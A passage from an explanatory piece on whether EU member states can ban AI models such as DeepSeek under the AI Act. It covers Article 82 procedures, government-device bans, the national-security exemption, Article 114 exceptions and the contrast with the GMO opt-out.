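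Governments do not vote at any stage of this procedure. Authorities that stay silent help extend one country's ban across the EU, much as abstentions in a GMO committee helped keep maize 1507 off the market. Until that happens, the app would remain on sale outside Spain.

Under Article 82, an authority can even act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified, but the article sets no deadline for its decision. The article will matter little before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

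National authorities cannot use these procedures against systems that fall under the AI Office's exclusive competence. Italy's market surveillance authority therefore cannot ban DeepSeek's own chatbot under the AI Act, although the Garante could order DeepSeek to stop processing data. The authority could ban a start-up's chatbot built on DeepSeek's model, but the model would stay available to others. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, if the authority lacked information about the model while investigating a high-risk system, it could ask the AI Office, and the Office would have to supply whatever it considered relevant within 30 days.

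#### Government devices and national security

Governments can decide which software their own staff may use. The Netherlands barred civil servants from using DeepSeek in February 2025, after its data protection authority warned that their data could end up in China (OECD, *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials*, 2025). Belgium later told federal employees to uninstall the app from work devices (Euractiv, *Belgium bans China's DeepSeek from government devices*).

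The Czech ban of 9 July 2025 is broader because it covers DeepSeek's websites and APIs as well as its apps, according to the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025). Officials therefore may not use other software that sends requests to DeepSeek's servers. These governments did not need the EU's permission, but their bans do not apply to private companies or citizens.

National security law could reach further. Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption mentions only systems, but the protection of national powers has no such limit, so a government could argue that it may exclude a model too.

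The closest recent case concerns telecoms equipment. Elisa, an Estonian operator, applied to use hardware and software from the Chinese company Huawei in its networks. In March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice that member states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a security risk, if the exclusion is proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026). Such opinions do not bind the court. By the same reasoning, a country could probably defend keeping a Chinese model out of its mobile networks or electricity grid. A ban on all sales would be much harder to justify, because most people use chatbots for purposes unrelated to national security.

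#### Asking the Commission for an exception

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the AI Act's legal bases, lets a country ask the Commission to approve stricter rules than an EU law permits. To introduce a new rule, the country must present new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment. It must also show that the problem is specific to that country and arose after the EU law was adopted. The Commission decides without a vote of governments, normally within six months, and if it misses the deadline, the request counts as approved.

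Austria tried this route against genetically modified crops, but in 2003 the Commission refused to let the province of Upper Austria ban them, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007. A ban on a frontier model would have even less chance, because the main dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, are much the same in every member state, and few of them concern the environment or workplaces. No government appears to have asked for an exception for an AI model.

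### No opt-out like the one for maize

Directive 2015/412 eventually let governments keep GM crops out of their fields, but the AI Act contains no similar opt-out for models. Its first recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, rules out national restrictions on AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The recital does not mention models, but the Act also sets common rules for putting them on the market. A country that banned a model because of a risk those rules already cover would probably break EU law, unless it could rely on national security.

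The Act authorises some stricter national rules for particular uses of AI. Under Article 2(11), a country can give workers more protection when employers use AI systems. It can also restrict remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, more tightly than the Act does.

Article 46 lets a country be more permissive than the rest of the EU in one situation. Its national authority can allow a high-risk system on its territory before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives. The Commission and other member states have 15 days to object.

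A national opt-out would also protect people less from a frontier model than from a crop. Farmers cannot plant a maize variety in French fields if France bans it, but someone in another country could still use a banned model to attack a French hospital's computers. A national ban is more useful against the kind of harm that concerned the Garante, where a company mishandles the data of the country's users.
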